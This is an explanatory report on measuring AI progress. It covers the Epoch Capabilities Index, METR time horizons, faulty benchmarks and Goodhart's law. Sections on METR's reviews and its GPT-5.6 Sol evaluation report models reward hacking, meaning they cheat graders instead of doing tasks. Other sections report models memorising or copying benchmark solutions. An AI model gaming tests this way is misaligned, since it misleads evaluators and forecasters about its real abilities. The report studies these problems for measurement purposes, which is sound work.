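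Two tests can be compared even if no model has taken both, as long as other tests connect them. This matters because the scores of models that took both can be a poor guide to the difference in difficulty. In the data that Epoch AI published with an earlier edition, only five models had scores on both GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder competition-style test. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the harder test. If the two tests had equal slopes, one model's scores would imply a difficulty gap of 4.7 logits and another's a gap of 7.0. Most of the information about the gap therefore has to come from tests of intermediate difficulty. For a similar reason, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, as few models had done well on them.

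The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the differences the same, so the predicted scores stay the same too. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also changes nothing. Epoch AI settles both choices by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

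For example, Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-4 would score 130 + 20 × (1.60 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 125.

### What one point means

One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Its effect on a score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles:

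| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success by e^0.08, or about 1.08, on WeirdML and by e^0.21, or about 1.23, on ARC-AGI. Forecasters can use these relationships to turn a predicted ECI into predicted benchmark scores, which are easier to check.

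The index's scale has no true zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. It's also doubtful that the scale has equal intervals. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

Ho and colleagues compared the scale with METR's time horizons to give it a more concrete meaning. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. By their formula, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a 22-fold increase in time horizon, or about 17% per point. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but any problems with the time horizon then carry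 over to the ECI.

### Revisions to past values

Every new score can change the estimates for old models, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. The estimate for OpenAI's o1 was 140.8 at its medium setting in the earlier edition, 142.3 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 142.7 in a later table. The model itself hadn't changed, but its estimate rose by 1.9 points, almost a tenth of the distance between the two reference models. Some of the increase may come from how Epoch AI combines results from a model's different settings.

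The reference models' scores are held fixed, so any change in the estimated gap between them changes the other models' scores. Suppose GPT-5 is 0.84 raw units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a newer model is 0.42 units above GPT-5, which gives the newer model an ECI of 160. If better data widen the gap between the reference models to 0.90 units and leave the newer model 0.42 above GPT-5, its ECI falls to 159.3. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that the reference values may also change as new models and benchmarks arrive.

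Forecasters should therefore take a whole series from one edition instead of adding new values to an old chart. A forecast that some model will reach 170 by a certain date should also state which edition will decide the result, because a revision could otherwise make the forecast right or wrong without any new model. The same care applies to claims that the ECI's growth has sped up, and to Anthropic's own version of such an index.

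### One ability or several?

The ECI assumes that a single number describes each model well enough, and there is good evidence for this. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Benchmarks from different categories correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that sparse data and long time ranges raise such correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A forecaster comparing this year's leading models can expect less agreement between benchmarks.

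Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether AI benchmarks measure one capability or several, using data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, imitate paid professional work or customer service. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When the analysis allowed three factors, one accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. The standard rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one, so the analysis gave no support for a separate ability behind the four work-related benchmarks.

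Release date accounted for about half the variance in that factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the effect of release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models do tend to be better.

Zhu then hid each work-related benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. An average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement. The result held with two to five factors, and when Zhu used 89 distinct models instead of 96 configurations. It reversed with tree-based prediction methods, although those were less accurate overall. Three factors also predicted most of the eight other benchmarks better than one factor did, so the extra information wasn't specific to professional work.

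These two results are compatible, because a single factor can account for most of the differences between models while a few smaller patterns still help predict particular tests. One index seems adequate for forecasting general progress. Forecasters interested in a particular kind of work should also look at the tests closest to it, because the index hides differences that matter there.

Some of those differences depend on who made the model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and that several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI likewise found one dominant dimension in benchmark scores, and called what remained after removing it "Claudiness". Epoch AI also cautions that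 a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

Comparisons with people show the limits of a single scale more clearly. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ranking can't reproduce both results, so an extension of the ECI uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. It places the best models above every group of human experts on scientific knowledge, but below the experts on abstract puzzles.

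Estimating the extra axes reliably takes more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible scores exist in that dataset, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The runs gave consistent axes only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption is a drawback for forecasters because it builds some of the upward trend into the estimates. The one-dimensional ECI is cruder, but it doesn't assume that models improve over time.

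### Getting more from a solved test

A solved test may not always need replacing. Two models can solve the same problem in very different ways, and the full transcripts of their work may show which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers built a saturated test from the tasks that the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved. They then tried to predict how capable newer models were on the remaining, harder tasks, using only transcripts of correct solutions to the easy ones.

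The best method was to have a language model compare two transcripts at a time. Across 16 newer models, this method's average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every newer model the average capability of the older ones. Simple features such as transcript length didn't do significantly better than the baseline.

The method was less reliable when a new type of model appeared. Calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. Forecasters would most want a warning when a new type of model departs from the old trend. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. It also depends on access to a model's reasoning, which developers of closed models often don't publish. Hiding the reasoning made the errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity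 and science.

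## What does the length of tasks an AI can complete tell a forecaster?

The Epoch Capabilities Index infers how hard a test is from the scores of the models that took it. METR's time horizon instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Human working time puts easy and hard tests on one scale. This is useful because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no existing test had both questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and questions hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

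### From stopwatch to horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026, TH1.1, has 228: 66 single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, so a program can mark the result. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest, in which the programmer must write code that processes payments and catches duplicates arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes.

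Next, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow outliers. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give five. If nobody attempted the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

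The model then attempts the same tasks, typically six to eight times each. Before these runs, METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks. After the runs, reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the work. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty:

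chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task. METR fits h and β to one model's passes and failures. The slope β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because some tasks are near-copies of each other, METR groups them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

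When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For a success rate of 80% the odds must be 4 to 1, which means that β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours and the slope β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β is 1, it is 3 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ more than twofold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

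### The trend and the tasks behind it

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, most estimates changed, some by half or more. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) | Change |
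|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but they fell for older models and rose for newer ones. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, with a doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Costa measured the same discrepancy when linking the two suites. The trend a forecaster extends therefore depends on METR's choice of tasks as well as on the models.

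The intervals have widened again as models have become too capable for the suite. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

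The chart is also incomplete. After the May update, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons, and it advises readers not to treat its reporting as a full record of the most capable models. A gap at the end of the series may only mean that METR has not had time to measure the newest models.

### Where the errors come from

In March 2026, METR reviewed how much its results depended on its own choices, and concluded that the selection of tasks mattered most. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR has human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. The intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

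A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but reduced Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench. On four of the RE-Bench problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

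One possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the training data. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and its own documentation shows Opus 4.6 doing well on similar optimisation problems. Both pieces of evidence come from the developer, but METR finds the scores legitimate. Either way, four problems account for most of a 40% difference in the headline number.

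The shape of the curve also causes errors. A logistic curve implies that a model with a horizon of many hours will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute, but models sometimes do. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which distorts the estimate for longer tasks. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

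METR found that other reasonable curves could put recent models' 50% horizons up to 35% lower and their 80% horizons up to twice as high. Giving every model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. But if all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so forecasters should be wary of treating a matching trend in the two as independent confirmation.

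METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure penalised steep slopes (a form of regularisation), which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January estimates in the table above predate this correction.

The human times are also noisy. METR compared people who had completed the same task and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. The factor is four for researchers' estimates. The largest values in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded and the best models' horizons are probably too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. It estimated that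 the horizons should be about 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% was plausible.

Leaving out failed human attempts may cause an error in the other direction. METR does so because its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

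The doubling time is more robust because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor, and the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down without changing its slope. An error in the horizon also has a modest effect on a forecast compared with an error in the growth rate. Going from Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.8 doublings, which would take about 15 months at one doubling every four months and 27 months at one every seven, a difference of a year. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, reaching 167 hours would require 1.3 more doublings, which would add five months at the faster rate.

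An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope of the trend line. In a note for METR on the original study's limitations, one of the study's main authors argues that even this wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But the author also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in estimating those times could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. According to ErnestScribbler, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers. The public data can't settle whether it did.

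### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often mistake it for the number of hours a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of small jobs also doesn't count as one long task. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

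METR's task lengths are also based on how long the work takes people who have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the code might need much less time for equivalent work. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

A model cannot be trusted with all work shorter than its 50% horizon, because it fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds if β is 0.6 and about 7 minutes if β is 1, but neither estimate is very reliable. Measuring the 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, because if 2% were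 broken, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Doubling the length of tasks an AI can complete doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take longer to fix. To work out how much time a model saves, a forecaster would have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves.

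The measure is not well defined for very long tasks. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR's tasks involve no interaction with people. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace an employee for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the job with no feedback at all. Nothing in the current tasks determines which meaning is correct, so there is no agreed way to check a forecast of when horizons will reach several years.

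### Horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon applies to a particular set of tasks. When METR used the same method in other domains, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models were poor at interpreting what they saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

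A forecaster can convert these gaps into delays if task lengths grow equally fast in both domains. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take about two years at one doubling every four months, or three to four years at one every seven months. This is a rough guide, since a single advance in computer vision could close much of the gap at once.

A result from freelance programming is harder to reconcile with METR's approach. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid jobs, price didn't predict whether models would succeed, although longer jobs should usually cost more. METR's note on limitations leaves this unexplained.

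Pay could be a poor guide to hours, since a client might pay extra for an urgent repair that takes twenty minutes. Or hours could be a poor guide to what models find difficult, at least across the range of jobs in that benchmark. These explanations have very different consequences for the time horizon, but OpenAI's result can't separate them because it contains prices instead of measured times. The result is a reason to check the link between time and difficulty in each new field before applying a time horizon to it.

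### Is duration enough?

Marcus considers the measure flawed because it equates a task's difficulty with the time an expert needs. In METR's own data, the two match only loosely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, it would have passed about half its attempts at each task close to its horizon.

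A loose match is tolerable if the tasks in the suite resemble the work a forecaster cares about, but critics argue that they don't. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and cites the original study's list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that goals at work may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. A suite with little of this messier work may give horizons that are too long.

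Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. This seems less damaging to the trend than the choice of tasks. Unusually fast testers would make every task look shorter and every horizon too low, which would mostly lower the trend line, while the choice of tasks could also change its slope.

METR concedes much of the argument about messy work. The original study found that models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that they score much lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. The note on limitations adds that developers can train their models on anything a program can grade. To keep an automatically graded test from overstating performance at work, METR would have to create more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which is hard.

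The defence of this metric is that its trend matters more than its level. Suppose the horizon on tidy tasks is 16 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon on messy tasks is one-eighth as long, or two hours. If that ratio stays constant, the messy horizon reaches 16 hours after three doublings, or one year. If the ratio halves every year, the messy horizon grows fourfold a year instead of eightfold and takes a year and a half to get there. A changing ratio matters more in longer forecasts.

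Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. He thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because they have to be marked automatically, and that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His main evidence is company data such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That is much lower than METR's figures would suggest. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because his comparison of growth rates covers only June to October at one company. METR's finding of similar trends across domains is evidence against a growing gap, but most of those domains were also tested with clear-cut tasks. METR's estimates of task length therefore look too high for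 real work, but their growth rate is still in dispute.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR released a major update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new task suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

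The longer tasks address the ceiling that made measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable. But if METR has to estimate how long these tasks take people, the older problem of missing human times returns, and it gets worse as tasks get longer.

The open-ended tasks address the criticism about messy work more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own job. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment about quality. Researchers also need this judgment when choosing what to work on next, and developers find it hard to train because there is no quick automatic check.

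Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful.

Those grades are only ordinal, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate a doubling time or a date when models will match METR's staff. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The best-measured trend therefore covers the part of AI research that a program can check, but the date when AI research is automated may depend more on the rest of the job.

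## What happens to a metric when developers optimise for it?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. AI developers put pressure on a benchmark when they use its scores to choose between versions of a model or train models on tasks similar to the benchmark's. Scores may then rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

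### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways this can happen, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant needs only noise. A score is partly ability and partly luck, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks good luck. Suppose that models' scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that half of the variance is noise. For a model that scores 70, the best estimate is

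expected ability = 50 + ½ × (70 − 50) = 60

The model's score is 2 standard deviations above average, but its expected ability is only 1 above on the same scale, because half of the variance in scores comes from ability. (Ability varies less than scores do, so the model's expected ability is about 1.4 standard deviations above average when measured in standard deviations of ability.) A forecaster who knows ability's share of the variance can make this correction, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to beat.

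The calculation assumes that noise and ability both follow a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large differences in ability, the link between score and ability can even reverse among the top scores. Leaked answers might produce such errors. If most models gain a point or two from leaked answers and one gains thirty, that model may rank first only because of the leak.

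*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. That may be right, but the variant still matters to forecasters because a chart of record scores shows only the maximums, which luck inflates even if nobody games the test.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the normal range breaks down at the extremes. For example, suppose that 15% of the tasks in a coding test have faulty marking. When models score around 40%, a higher score means better programming. Near 85%, only the faulty tasks are left, so a model can gain more points only by knowing or guessing what the marking requires.

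The causal variant involves changing something that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people will find an answer, may learn to rate longer answers more highly. A developer who optimises for its ratings then gets longer answers that are no better.

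In the adversarial variant, the people optimising for a metric have different goals from the people using it. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Readers of its leaderboard want to know which model is best, while companies want their own models to rank highly. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version Meta had released publicly.

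### The rise and fall of SWE-bench

The programming benchmark SWE-bench has had several of these problems. It uses resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check that the fix does what was asked, and others check that nothing else broke. When the benchmark came out in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems.

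Some of the problems in SWE-bench were impossible as written. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that the request didn't specify, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the request. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and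 recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% is not the fault rate of the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number 82, or about 16% of the 500. That is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score was about 84%, and the best model had almost reached it.

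SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models had copied solutions.

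OpenAI's models compete on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But even its higher count of broken tasks can't account for the whole rise on SWE-bench Pro. At the start, models passed sound tasks making up at most 23.3% of the benchmark. By the end, the best model had passed sound tasks making up at least 46.2%, even if it also passed every broken task. The number of sound tasks passed therefore at least roughly doubled. However, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so at least 8 to 14 points of the final 80.3%, depending on the count, must have come from broken ones.

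### Contamination and faulty tests

Contamination raises the scores of models that have seen the answers. Faulty tests can lower every model's score by being too strict, or let bad work pass by being too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

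OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified separately from its review of faulty tests. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. This shows that they had been trained on part of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores. GPT-5.2's results give a better clue, because it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. Some may have been lucky guesses, but in at least one case the model's reasoning included information about a later version of the software.

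Faulty tasks lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so the two problems can partly offset each other. Suppose that 16% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that nobody can pass without inside knowledge, and that a model can solve 90% of the rest. It should score 76%. If it has also memorised the answers to a third of the faulty tasks, it scores 81%. A forecaster who only subtracts the effect of memorisation gets 76% and underestimates the model. Deleting the faulty tasks gives 90%, which is correct here. In practice, the model may also have memorised answers to sound tasks, which would still inflate its score after the faulty ones are deleted.

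### Why automatically graded tasks improve fastest

Developers can train for a benchmark without leaked answers. A program that can grade a task can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. SWE-bench draws its tasks from the history of public software projects, and a developer can build thousands of similar tasks from other projects in the same way.

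Human grading would make training much more expensive. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 tasks, with 64 attempts at each. If a person needs half an hour to grade an attempt, the grading takes 320,000 hours, or about 160 years of full-time work. A program running on enough computers can grade all the attempts in days.

Optimising for a metric can produce real gains in ability, unlike contamination. A model trained on thousands of coding tasks may become much better at fixing bugs that come with clear tests. But its improvement on those tasks may be weak evidence of its ability to decide which bugs matter, because that ability has no automatic grader.

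Benchmark designers add to the imbalance because they also prefer automatic grading. *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advises that a benchmark should need no more human input once it is built. This is sensible advice for getting researchers to use a benchmark, but it skews the best-measured trends towards work that developers can easily train for. Forecasters of other kinds of work would probably do better to treat those growth rates as optimistic than as typical.

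### One model with three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much reward hacking can affect a metric. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
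|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

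None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether it could have. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The standard rule also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any cheating it missed still counts as a success.

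METR doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

Reward hacking can therefore make progress look slower as well as faster. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a slightly shorter horizon than the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. A forecaster could read that as a slowdown when it may only show that the newer model cheats more often. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the same model might get a different horizon with different instructions.

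### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of the versions they rejected.

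To measure how much developers can gain by submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

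LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It argues that the simulation's result depends on how much the versions differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose that amount arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the effect disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also says that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, and that developers may submit as many versions as they like if there is capacity. It sees nothing wrong with helping companies find their best model.

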